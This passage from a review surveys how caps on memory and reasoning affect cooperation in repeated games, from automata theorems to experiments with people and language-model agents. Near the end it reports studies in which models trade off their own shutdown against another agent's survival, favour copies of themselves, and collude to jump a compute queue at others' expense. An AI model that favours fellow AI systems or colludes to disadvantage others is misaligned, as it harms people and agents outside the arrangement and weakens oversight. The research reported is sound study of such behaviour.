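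Oesterheld and colleagues proved a folk theorem showing that two of these agents can come arbitrarily close to any outcome that gives each more than its security level, including mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, they might both cooperate in 90% of rounds and use the rest for tests, in which one agent tries an action while the other defects. Defecting earns the tester only 1 point, so it can justifiably reject a hypothesis that predicts 5. If both agents test each action equally often, they each average about 2.9 points per round.

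Many standard learning methods can't reach this outcome. They compare each reward with what another action would have earned against the same move by the opponent, and defecting always earns more in that comparison.

As with the earlier folk theorems, cooperation is only one of the possible outcomes, and the example above depends on careful coordination of the tests. If one agent tested defection while the other was still cooperating, a hypothesis that predicted 4 points for defecting would be correct, and the agent could no longer reject it.

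These agents need more computing time than the hypotheses they test, but only slightly more. Otherwise a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different action and promise the maximum reward, and the agent would never test it. The folk theorem also holds for any set of hypotheses, so an agent with a tighter limit could simply consider simpler ones. The folk theorem is therefore weaker evidence than Critch's theorem is that cooperation needs a minimum amount of computation.

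### Setting a limit that is neither too high nor too low

A limit on computation may be too low as well as too high, and there can be a gap between the ranges that suit different mechanisms. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the 1994 result on automata covers agents that carry up to 76 bits of memory from one round to the next. In the illustration above, FairBot needs room for a proof of 11,400 characters. An agent with one kilobyte of memory has more than the 1994 result covers and could easily count the rounds, but it couldn't store the proof, so neither result would give a designer reason to expect cooperation.

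A designer could avoid some of this conflict by limiting memory between rounds separately from computation within each round. An agent might carry only a few dozen bits from one round to the next and still have plenty of time and working memory to examine its opponent's code. The lower bound would still rise as other agents' programs became longer, so a limit that at first allowed cooperation could later prevent it, even if the limited agent never changed.

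## Simulated populations and people with restricted memory

The theorems show that cooperative equilibria exist, but mutual defection also remains an equilibrium under every cap and charge. Whether limited players reach a cooperative equilibrium or mutual defection depends on how they find their strategies. Researchers have studied this by letting simple strategies compete and reproduce in computer simulations, and by restricting what people can remember during a game.

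### Automata that evolve

Ho (1996), in *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information processing costs*, simulated a population of finite automata playing a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. A genetic algorithm produced each new generation by copying the more successful machines and varying them at random. The first generation defected frequently, but the population evolved to cooperate without being given the kind of shared plan that the business-card construction requires.

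Ho then added two kinds of penalty. The penalty that increased with the size of the machine destroyed the cooperation, but the one that increased with how often a machine changed state did not reduce it.

Rubinstein's charge on states suggests an explanation for the first result, because it gives each machine a reason to drop the states it keeps only for punishment. A charge on changing state applies to those states only when the machine uses them. Two grim machines that cooperate throughout never change state, so they incur no charge. A machine that defects only in the last of N rounds has to change state N − 1 times to gain 2 points, so in a long game even a small charge per change would cancel that gain.

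A penalty of this kind discourages counting without discouraging the threat of punishment, which is what a designer would want. In a software agent, however, almost every operation changes the contents of memory, so the designer would have to decide which changes to penalize.

How size is penalised matters too. According to Ueda (2021), in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium*, the economists Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson showed that stable strategies in their evolutionary model must maximise the two players' combined payoff, which means full cooperation at the standard payoffs. Their penalty only broke ties between strategies with equal payoffs, as in Abreu and Rubinstein's 1988 model. *Supergames Played by Finite Automata with Finite Costs of Complexity* (1996) used a penalty that counts even when payoffs differ and got a folk theorem, in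 which full cooperation is one of many possible outcomes.

### Longer memory in games without a known end

Several simulations have found that longer memory helps cooperation. *Effects of increasing the number of players and memory size* (Hauert and Schuster, 1997) simulated an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma between players who choose their moves with some randomness. *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites that study and *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (Hilbe and co-authors, 2017) as evidence that longer memory can increase cooperation.

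Stewart and Plotkin (2016) worked out a reason for this in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*. In their model, n players repeatedly decide whether to contribute an amount C to a common pool, and each contribution produces a benefit B that all n players share equally. With n = 2, B = 1.2 and C = 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A player earns 0.6 by defecting on a cooperator, 0.2 if both cooperate, 0 if both defect, and −0.4 by cooperating with a defector.

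A player with a memory of m rounds knows how many times it cooperated in those rounds and how many times its opponents did, and it cooperates with a probability that depends on these two numbers. In the two-player game, a strategy has 4 probabilities for a memory of one round and 36 for a memory of five.

Stewart and Plotkin call a cooperative strategy robust if, once the whole population uses it, no mutant that breaks the cooperation can earn more than the others. They define robust defecting strategies in the same way. In *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, Stewart and Plotkin checked their calculations by drawing a million strategies at random and testing them against 100,000 random mutants. Cooperative strategies made up a larger share of the robust strategies when players had longer memories.

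Longer memory does this by making punishment more effective. A player who remembers several rounds can spot a rare defection among many cooperative moves and punish it. A defector with the same memory can spot a rare cooperative move, but punishing it changes little because the defector would have defected anyway.

With longer memory, a larger share of the possible strategies are robust and cooperative, so random mutation is more likely to find one. The extra memory does not make the best strategies any better. Press and Dyson's work implies that if a strategy based on only the last round keeps cooperation stable against all opponents with the same memory, it also does so against opponents with longer memory.

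Stewart and Plotkin also let memory evolve. They started with ten players who remembered one round, and defecting strategies dominated at first. When the players met in pairs, memory grew longer, cooperators replaced defectors and the average payoff rose five- to tenfold. Longer memories spread because strategies that used them were better at invading those that were not robust. When longer memory carried a payoff penalty, memory settled at an intermediate length and cooperation increased less.

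Other work on games without a known end suggests that longer memory need not undermine cooperation. Ueda studied two players who take turns learning the best reply to each other. Among deterministic strategies that use only the last round, three can form an equilibrium when both players use the same one: grim, always-defect, and win-stay lose-shift. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. Ueda proved that these remain equilibria when both players can learn strategies with longer memory. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) found that players who react to an opponent's last n moves can sustain full cooperation even if the opponent's memory is longer.

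A very tight cap on recall could even remove a defence against exploitation. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, discuss "friendly rivals", strategies that cooperate fully with copies of themselves but never let an opponent earn more than they do. No strategy with one round of memory is a friendly rival. Tit-for-tat comes close, but a single mistake ends full cooperation between two copies of it. A cap of one round would rule out friendly rivals while still permitting Press and Dyson's extortion.

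### Why the simulations disagree

In *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation*, Horvath, Kovarik and Mengel describe a case in which populations with strongly limited memory cooperated more than populations with larger memory. Their agents play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network, and learn about others' past behaviour from their own experience and their neighbours'.

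Unlike players in Stewart and Plotkin's game, who remember only the game they are playing, agents in this network model also remember how others have behaved towards third parties. One defection can therefore affect the defector's relations with several neighbours.

Stewart and Plotkin's game differs from the games in Neyman's theorems mainly in that it never ends, so longer memory cannot help a player defect in the last round and only improves punishment. When the players know the number of rounds, the same memory could help a player count them. The simulations therefore don't contradict the theorems, but they suggest that limiting memory in open-ended interactions could weaken punishment without any benefit.

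Group size also changes the result. A player who stops contributing saves the cost, C, and loses only its own share of the benefit, B/n. With a benefit of 1.2 and a cost of 1, a player gains 0.4 by defecting in a group of two and 0.88 in a group of ten. When all ten members of the population played in a single group, memory grew to only two rounds in 50,000 generations, and defectors stayed more common than cooperators. *An experimental study of n person iterated prisoners dilemma game* (1995) also found that evolving strategies were less likely to cooperate in large groups.

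Punishment becomes ineffective in that single group because selection depends on relative payoffs. Players copy others who earn more than they do, so a defector spreads if it earns more than the rest of the population. When a population of ten plays in pairs, each cooperator meets the defector in only one of its nine games and earns the full payoff in the other eight, so a punished defector earns less than the cooperators. When all ten play together, punishing the defector lowers everyone else's payoff just as much.

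Real agents might face similar selection if owners copied whichever agents earned most. But these simulations draw new strategies at random, which owners would not do, and a language model starts with habits learned from human text. The proportion of all possible strategies that are robust is therefore a poor guide to which strategy such an agent will adopt.

Small changes in payoffs can also reverse a result. Kretz (2018), in *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, entered every deterministic strategy of a given memory size, so the outcome did not depend on which strategies a researcher chose. If players remember only the opponent's last move, there are eight strategies. Kretz repeatedly eliminated those with below-average scores. Always-defect won at the standard payoffs, where defecting on a cooperator earns 5. When that payoff was reduced to 4, tit-for-tat won if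 strategies also played against copies of themselves, and always-defect won if they did not.

### Forgetting and short records

Most of these simulations assume that players' memories, however limited, are accurate. Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues (2011), in *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies*, tested that assumption on 216 people. Participants saw a series of simulated partners cooperate or defect, and later had to recall what each had done last. They were wrong 9.5% of the time with five partners and 24% of the time with fifteen, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

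The researchers then simulated populations of 99 agents that started with nine strategies, and varied how often the agents misremembered a partner's move. When errors were rare, grim usually took over the population and the agents cooperated. Cooperation broke down at the error rates people had shown in the memory test.

Tit-for-tat is also vulnerable to memory errors. If two players use it and each has the same small chance of misremembering the other's last move, each cooperates in only half of the rounds in the long run, however small that chance is. Both then average 2.25 points per round instead of 3. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* simulated agents that sometimes forget a partner's last move and fall back on a basic behaviour. Tit-for-tat lost its dominance, and populations ended up either cooperating about half of the time or defecting completely.

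An agent with capped recall remembers only the most recent rounds, but it remembers them accurately. A forgetful agent may misremember what its partner did, and so punish a partner who cooperated or reward one who defected. If a designer used software to summarise an agent's history, errors in the summary could therefore do more damage than leaving out the older rounds.

A limit can also apply to how agents learn rather than how they play. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* describes simulated players who change their strategies according to recent payoffs. Players who considered only their last payoff became less forgiving than players who considered all of them, although moderate cooperation could still evolve. When players considered their last two, three or four payoffs, cooperation came close to the level reached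 with perfect memory. A developer who restricted how much experience an agent learns from might therefore see little effect on cooperation until the limit was extremely tight.

### People with a second task

In *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Milinski and Wedekind, 1998), students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some played without interruption, while others had to take a turn at the card game Memory after each round. Most of the uninterrupted students used "Pavlovian" strategies, variants of win-stay lose-shift. The rest of this group used generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection.

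Generous tit-for-tat became more common when the card game interrupted play. Students who kept using Pavlovian strategies did worse at the card game but better in the prisoner's dilemma. Both strategies respond to what the other player does, so the card game mainly changed how students reciprocated.

Counting automaton states would not have predicted this change, because win-stay lose-shift and tit-for-tat both need two. But a person using win-stay lose-shift has to combine their own last move with the other player's, while a person using tit-for-tat needs only the other player's. A cap on states may therefore be a poor guide to which strategies a different kind of player finds difficult.

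Soutschek and Schubert (2016), in *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma*, tried to identify which use of memory mattered for cooperation. Participants played against a computer that copied their previous move 80% of the time. In the first experiment, 19 people also watched a stream of letters as they played. When they only had to watch for one fixed letter, they cooperated more often after the computer cooperated than after it defected. When they had to notice whether each letter matched the one before, this difference disappeared, because they cooperated after defections more often than they did in the fixed-letter task.

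Two further experiments, with 15 and 18 people, had participants hold up to six or ten digits in memory. Participants still responded to the computer's moves. They cooperated in 74% and 72% of rounds after it had cooperated, and in 54% after it had defected. The heavier load made no significant difference. Constantly updating information therefore seems to interfere with reciprocity more than storing it does, although samples this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

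The first experiment also shows why more cooperation is not always an improvement. Participants who cooperated after a defection were failing to retaliate, and an opponent who noticed could have exploited them. A restriction that had the same effect on an AI agent would weaken the threat of retaliation that the theorems rely on.

Later results on mental load are mixed. *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations* (Mieth, Bell and Buchner, 2016) found that memory load did not affect cooperation in a sequential prisoner's dilemma. The two experiments in *Morality in the time of cognitive famine* found less cooperation when people had to remember something while deciding, but no effect from the accumulated strain of earlier memory tasks.

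*A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation* offers a possible reason for such differences. In that study, greater demands on memory made people more likely to follow their default social tendency. A memory load would then increase cooperation among people inclined to cooperate and reduce it among people inclined to defect.

The main lesson of these experiments for artificial agents is that a restriction can change an agent's strategy without changing how often it cooperates. The experiments can't show how severe a restriction should be, because a second task such as a card game takes up a person's attention as well as memory, and nobody can say how many bits of memory it occupies.

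### People shown only recent rounds

Ma and colleagues controlled memory more directly, by changing how much of the past people could see. They divided 368 students into 46 groups of eight. In each round, the computer paired students at random within their group. The screen showed what the two had done in their last 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 meetings, depending on the condition. Because partners were anonymous, students had to rely on the screen for a partner's past behaviour. The game lasted 150 rounds, so each pair met about 21 times.

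A player earned 3 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Students in every condition at first cooperated about half the time. Cooperation fell to about 10% among those who saw no history, but eventually rose above 50% in the other four conditions.

Cooperation was highest, at about 60%, when students saw two past meetings, and was significantly lower when they saw none or four. This is strong evidence that some memory is better than none. The evidence that longer memory reduces cooperation rests mainly on the comparison between two meetings and four. The experiment did not establish that two is better than one or three.

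Between 70% and 80% of the students were conditional cooperators, who mostly cooperated with partners whose visible record was mostly cooperative. Ma and colleagues suggest that a longer record gives these students more confidence in a partner who has always cooperated, but also keeps old defections visible, and people react more strongly to defections than to cooperation.

Their model illustrates both effects. When a conditional cooperator meets a partner whose visible moves were all cooperative, it cooperates with probability 0.70 if it sees one meeting, 0.91 if it sees two and 0.99 if it sees four. If half of the partner's visible moves were defections, the probability is 0.80 with two meetings and 0.76 with four. The model reproduces the peak at two meetings. However, the close match is weak evidence for the explanation, because the model's two parameters were fitted to the average cooperation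 rates in only four conditions.

Stewart and Plotkin's players could evolve to make good use of a longer record, for example by forgiving an old defection, whereas the students already had their reactions before the experiment. Whether a longer history would help or harm an AI agent may depend on whether the agent is more like the evolved players or the students. An agent trained on human text could share the human tendency to dwell on defections.

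Other experiments suggest that people make little use of rounds before the most recent one. *Three is a crowd in iterated prisoner's dilemmas* (2012) reports that in groups of two to five people, choices depended on the previous round but not significantly on earlier ones. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2024), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed 12 experiments and identified three types of player (defectors, cautious cooperators and strong cooperators), whose behaviour they could describe with strategies that use only the previous round. If most players already ignore older rounds, a cap that removes those rounds should have little effect on how they play.

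Of these experiments, the one by Ma and colleagues most resembles limiting an AI agent's recall by deleting old rounds from its input. The students kept their full reasoning ability and could still count the rounds. However, they knew only that the game would stop at random after 150 to 200 rounds, so the experiment did not test whether hiding past moves prevents players from defecting in a known last round. An agent that sees only its last two rounds could still defect in the final round if its input included the round number or the date.

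## Language-model agents with restricted memory and reasoning

A language-model agent usually knows about earlier rounds only from its input, so deleting old rounds from that input limits what it can recall. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such limits on seven openly available models. Many of the models cooperated most when they could see only the last few rounds, much as the students in Ma and colleagues' experiment cooperated most when they saw two past meetings.

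### How history length affected cooperation

Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds. Liu and colleagues told each agent that there was a 99% chance of another round and that its goal was to maximise its total long-run payoff. Before each move, the agent received the rules, the current round number and the results of the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. It then wrote brief reasoning and chose a move. The researchers ran each combination of model, game and history length three times.

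They used the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which self-interest leads to a poor result in a single round:

- In the public goods game, three players each have 1 point and either keep it or put it into a pool. The pool grows by half and the players share it equally. If all contribute they get 1.5 each, but any one of them would gain half a point by keeping its own.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, the lower claimant also takes 2 points from the other. Claiming 5 counts as cooperation, but each player gains by claiming slightly less than the other.
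- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds. Both get 10 if the first invests and the second shares. If the second keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets 0. If neither cooperates, both get 4.

The table gives the average cooperation rate of the seven models.

| Game | No history | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
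| Prisoner's dilemma | 43% | 100% | 98% | 88% | 87% |
| Public goods game | 14% | 73% | 78% | 63% | 51% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 31% | 63% | 74% | 59% | 39% |
| Trust game | 4% | 51% | 58% | 40% | 23% |

Agents that could not see earlier rounds cooperated little. They could not reward cooperation or punish defection, so each round was in effect a separate game, even though they were told to expect more rounds. Seeing one earlier round was enough for almost full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, however, Gemma-3-12B never contributed when it saw one round, and contributed 74% of the time when it saw two.

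Liu and colleagues report that longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The size of the effect varied greatly. In the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation fell from 92.7% with two rounds of history to 7.3% with 80, while Mistral-7B's fell only from 37.8% to 34.8%.

In the prisoner's dilemma, one model accounts for most of the decline in cooperation. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time with two rounds of history and 20.6% with 80, and its average payoff fell from 189 points per round to 114, where full cooperation yields 200 and mutual defection 100. Mistral-7B's cooperation fell from 96.9% to 85.3%. The other five models always cooperated with either history length, so a cap on history would not have helped them.

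Those five are among ten combinations that Liu and colleagues call immune, on the grounds that cooperation stayed at 95% or more whatever the history length. But nine of the ten fell below 95% with no history, and Llama-4-Scout-17B made the cooperative claim in the traveler's dilemma only 0.4% of the time when it saw one round. With at least two rounds of history, all ten stayed at 90% or above. No model was immune in all four games. Llama-3.3-70B came closest, with almost full cooperation in three of them, but in the trust game its cooperation fell from 100% with one round of history to 6.9% with 80.

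Some of the apparent collapses in cooperation also reduced players' payoffs less than the cooperation rates suggest. In the traveler's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation rate fell from 88.9% with two rounds to 8.0% with 80, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97. The agents had apparently settled on claims of 4, which count as failures to cooperate but yield nearly as much as claims of 5.

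### Why a longer record reduced cooperation

With an 80-round history, a defection and any retaliation that followed each stay visible for 80 rounds. With a two-round history, two rounds of mutual cooperation remove every trace of a dispute. One player still has to cooperate first, and the agents' written reasoning suggests that a short history made them more likely to do so. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B with two visible rounds switched to cooperation after a defection and wrote that this might break the pattern. With 80 visible rounds, it wrote that the other player always defected, and it continued to defect too.

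Liu and colleagues also counted words in about 378,000 pieces of written reasoning. Words about risk and betrayal were about as common with long histories as with short ones, but words about cooperation became rarer, falling from 36 per thousand words to 15 in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. These counts are weak evidence about causes, since an agent that is about to defect has less reason to write about cooperation.

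A better test, using the trust game, kept the history at 80 rounds but in some runs replaced all except the most recent few with invented records of mutual cooperation. The table compares how often agents cooperated when shown this altered history, a real history of 80 rounds, or a real history of two.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented rounds, then 2 real | 2 real rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
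| Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 84% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 36% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 97% | 51% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2% | 88% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 45% | 38% |

The altered history was as long as the real one, so input length can't explain the low cooperation in the first column. The content of the record matters more. When 40 of the 80 rounds were real, cooperation by Gemma-3-12B and Llama-4-Scout-17B fell back to about 11% and 12%.

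All five models also cooperated more with the invented history than with a short one, so a long record could raise or lower cooperation depending on whether it showed cooperation or defection. A cap on recall removes both kinds of record, so it helps only when the older rounds show less cooperation than the agents would choose without seeing them. Inventing a cooperative record instead of capping recall would be dangerous, because an agent could not tell that its partner had been defecting for 78 rounds.

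### Training an agent to look ahead

Liu and colleagues then tried to get the same improvement without shortening the history. They collected reasoning that several models had produced in the public goods game and used another language model to pick out passages focused on future consequences. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 of these passages and tested it in all four games.

| Game, with 80 rounds of history | Before training | After training |
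|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100% |
| Public goods game | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100% |

The training examples came only from the public goods game, but the improvement carried over to three other games. The improvement was less reliable in the traveler's dilemma, where 12% to 25% of runs at some history lengths still ended in a race to the lowest claim. The model's scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and programming changed by less than three percentage points.

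This training looks like a better remedy than a cap on history, since the agent keeps its full record and cooperates more than it did with any short history. But the model may have learned to cooperate whatever happens rather than to look ahead. Liu and colleagues selected the training passages for their reasoning and not for the move that followed, yet 98% of the passages with this style of reasoning ended in cooperation. When copies of a model play each other, an agent that always cooperates gets a perfect score, and so does one that would retaliate if the other defected. Playing the trained model against a persistent defector would distinguish the two.

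### Removing the written reasoning

In another set of runs, agents had to give their move immediately, without writing any reasoning first. The largest differences were for Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-7B. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the trust game when it answered immediately and in 6.9% of rounds when it reasoned first. Mistral-7B contributed in every round of the public goods game without reasoning and in 50.3% of rounds with it.

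For each of these examples, Liu and colleagues chose the game in which reasoning did the model the most harm. Across all 28 combinations, the average cooperation rate fell from 77% with two rounds of history to 50% with 80 when agents reasoned, and from 75% to 60% when they didn't. Written reasoning therefore seems to account for some of the decline, but far from all. Even without reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 96.8% to 25.3%.

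Reasoning sometimes increased cooperation. Gemma-3-12B contributed in 53% of rounds of the public goods game when it reasoned over 80 rounds of history, and never when it answered immediately. Without reasoning, an agent acts on its first response, whether or not it is cooperative. In the traveler's dilemma, Gemma-3-12B cooperated fully when it answered immediately.

### Short-memory agents among long-memory agents

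A developer who shortens one agent's history can't shorten its partners' histories. Liu and colleagues therefore had agents that saw two rounds of history play with copies of the same model that saw 80.

In the trust game, the short-memory agent cooperated more than its partner for all five models tested. With Llama-4-Scout-17B, for example, its cooperation rate was 32.3% and its partner's was 4.2%. Part of this gap may come from the players' roles rather than their memory, because the short-memory agent was always Player 1 and only Player 2 can gain by defecting on a cooperator.

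The public goods game gives all three players the same incentives, so it allows a fairer comparison. The table shows the results when one short-memory agent played with two long-memory agents.

| Model | Short-memory agent contributes | Long-memory agents contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.9% | 58.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.7% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.9% | 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 90.7% | 89.8% |
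| Mistral-7B | 70.6% | 48.8% |

The gap is large for GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B and small or absent for the others. Where it is large, the short-memory agent earns less than the other players. At GPT-OSS-20B's rates, the three players contribute a combined average of 0.48 points per round, and each gets back half of that, or 0.24. The short-memory agent therefore averages 1 − 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.86 points, while the others average 1.19. Its willingness to try again took it below its security level, the 1 point it could have guaranteed itself by never contributing.

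Adding long-memory agents usually reduced the group's overall cooperation. With Mistral-7B, groups contributed 76% of the time when all three agents had short memories, 62% when one had a long memory, 56% when two did and 51% when all did. With Llama-4-Scout-17B, however, mixed groups contributed about 90% of the time, more than groups with only short memories (83%) or only long ones (46%).

### Why this is not the mechanism in the theorems

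Neyman's caps sustain cooperation by stopping players from counting to a last round that both know in advance. The agents in *The Memory Curse* had no known last round. They expected the game to continue with 99% probability, and even players without computational limits can cooperate under those conditions.

The short history would not have prevented the agent from counting rounds anyway, because its input included the round number. In the prisoner's dilemma, a strategy that depends only on the last two rounds needs at most 16 states, far below the limit of 499 that is low enough to sustain cooperation between grim players over 500 rounds. But that comparison assumes that a player must use its own states to count.

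A short history instead raised cooperation by hiding old defections from the models. This is nearly the opposite of the theorems, where a cap must leave players enough memory for lasting punishment. The problem for the language models was long punishment, which followed defections that might have been stray moves and continued after it had stopped helping either player.

The two effects could therefore conflict. In a game with a known end, an agent that forgives quickly gives its opponent less reason to fear retaliation. To test Neyman's mechanism on language models, an experimenter would have to announce which round is last, remove every clue to the current round's number and compare agents with different amounts of memory. The agents would also need a reason to defect at the end, which many of these models might not have, since they strongly tend to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

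### Reasoning in single-round games

A limit on reasoning might promote cooperation more directly, by stopping an agent from working out that it would gain more by defecting. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in a single-round, four-player public goods game, where contributions double before the players share them. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered in one step. Its contribution rate fell by about 60% when it first worked through five or six steps of reasoning, and was 33% with 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect.

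Li and Shirado also compared models from four companies with versions built to reason before answering. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in a single prisoner's dilemma.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100 | 96 |

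*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models tend to become free-riders in public goods games.

Defection is the better move for a self-interested player in a single round, so reasoning had arguably just helped the OpenAI and Google models find that move. The other two rows show why a limit on reasoning would be an unreliable safeguard. DeepSeek V3 defected almost every time without reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated almost every time with it. An agent's choice depends on its training, whether or not it reasons.

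Reasoning also made some models punish less often. When a model could pay to punish a player who had treated a third party badly, GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and the reasoning model o1 in 59. The effect differed between companies, and DeepSeek's reasoning model punished slightly more often than its non-reasoning counterpart in the same game. An agent whose reasoning leads it to avoid costly punishment could weaken cooperation in repeated games even if it never defects first.

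Li and Shirado then had groups of four agents, using GPT-4o, o1 or both, play ten rounds without telling them how many there would be. Groups with only GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups with only o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less. GPT-4o then reduced its contributions while o1 raised its somewhat, and groups with two of each ended with less than 50% cooperation. So an owner who deployed the reasoning model would gain an advantage over others in the same group, but if every owner did so, all would earn less.

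### Newer models and other ways to sustain cooperation

By the following year, turning off reasoning no longer restored cooperation. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o. They used single rounds of the same four games and told each model to maximise its own points. All the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated more, in about half of its decisions in three games and a fifth in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that even models that answer immediately may have learned from examples of reasoning during training.

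They then compared four ways to make cooperation worthwhile, none of which restricts the agents' computation:

- Under repetition, the same agents keep playing, with an 80% chance of another round, and can see the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, agents change partners each round and can see a new partner's recent record. In one version they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
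- Under mediation, agents can hand their decision to a program with published rules. The program can cooperate for everyone if all of them delegate to it, and defect for those who delegated if anyone stays out.
- Under contracts, agents agree on payments that depend on their moves.

A simple contract shows how the last of these works. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting on a cooperator gives the defector 3 and the cooperator 0. If the contract requires a player who defects on a cooperator to transfer 2 points to the other, defecting on a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperation is then the better move whatever the other player does.

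Tewolde and colleagues measured average payoffs on a scale from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates. They also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned most.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 23% | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not tested |
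| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, simple strategies can sustain full cooperation under all of these mechanisms, given some technical conditions on how much history the agents see. The agents' actual behaviour differed widely. Competition between models increased cooperation under every mechanism with which Tewolde and colleagues tested it, but reduced cooperation further when there was no mechanism.

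More capable agents generally did better under these arrangements. With mediation, both versions of Gemini 3 Flash averaged over 85% on the same scale, while GPT-4o averaged 24%. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best move but still chose at random to remain unpredictable. A limit that made agents worse at understanding a mediator or a contract could therefore reduce cooperation.

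Tewolde and colleagues also compared showing agents two rounds of history in the prisoner's dilemma with showing them four. The number of rounds made no consistent difference when the same agents kept playing each other. When agents changed partners, those that saw two rounds earned somewhat more than those that saw four (49% against 42% with the simpler records, and 54% against 41% with the fuller ones). These results fit those of Liu and colleagues, who found large declines mainly with longer histories, and none in the prisoner's dilemma for most models. More surprisingly, agents with changing partners tended to earn more when another round was less likely. In theory, a shorter expected future weakens the reason to cooperate, so equilibrium arguments may be a poor guide to how these models respond to a change in the rules.

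Better cooperation between agents can also harm people or other agents outside it. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents that competed for cheap computing time. Two agents could end up moving each other forward in the queue and delaying the rest, although nobody had told them to work together. Telling the agents to behave fairly often did not prevent this.

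### Frontier models in late 2026

More recent results contradict the idea that models become less cooperative as they become more capable. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in a simulated economy. Each agent earned credits by completing tasks, paid 10 credits per round for upkeep, and would shut down permanently if its balance fell below zero. In each round, the model chose between packages of work that gave different numbers of credits to itself and to another agent, which would not learn of the choice.

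Claude Fable 5.1 valued credits for nearly any other agent as highly as credits for itself, and it accepted its own shutdown to keep another agent running. Making its choices public had little effect, so the prospect of future favours probably doesn't explain this generosity. GPT-5.6 Sol valued the other agent's credits as highly as its own only when the prompt described that agent as a continuation or copy of itself, or as having similar goals. It became more generous to other agents when future partners could see its choices. GLM 5.3 behaved much like GPT-5.6 Sol.

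Shortening the record of past choices could remove GPT-5.6 Sol's incentive to protect its reputation, but would probably change little for Claude Fable 5.1, which was generous even without such a record. However, Fable's generosity gives a partner in a repeated game no incentive to cooperate in return, since the partner receives the same treatment whatever it does.

The instructions may explain much of the contrast with *CoopEval*. Tewolde and colleagues told their models to maximise their own points, whereas Perrault and Wilder's standard prompt said that there was no correct answer. When Perrault and Wilder described the task as a repeated evaluation scored by the average number of credits a model earned, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became much less generous and Claude Fable 5.1 began to favour copies of itself, even though the models' memory and reasoning settings had not changed. An owner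 who wants an agent to compete could therefore undo much of its cooperation with a sentence in the prompt, whatever limit a developer had placed on its memory.

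## Trials of stronger models against weaker ones

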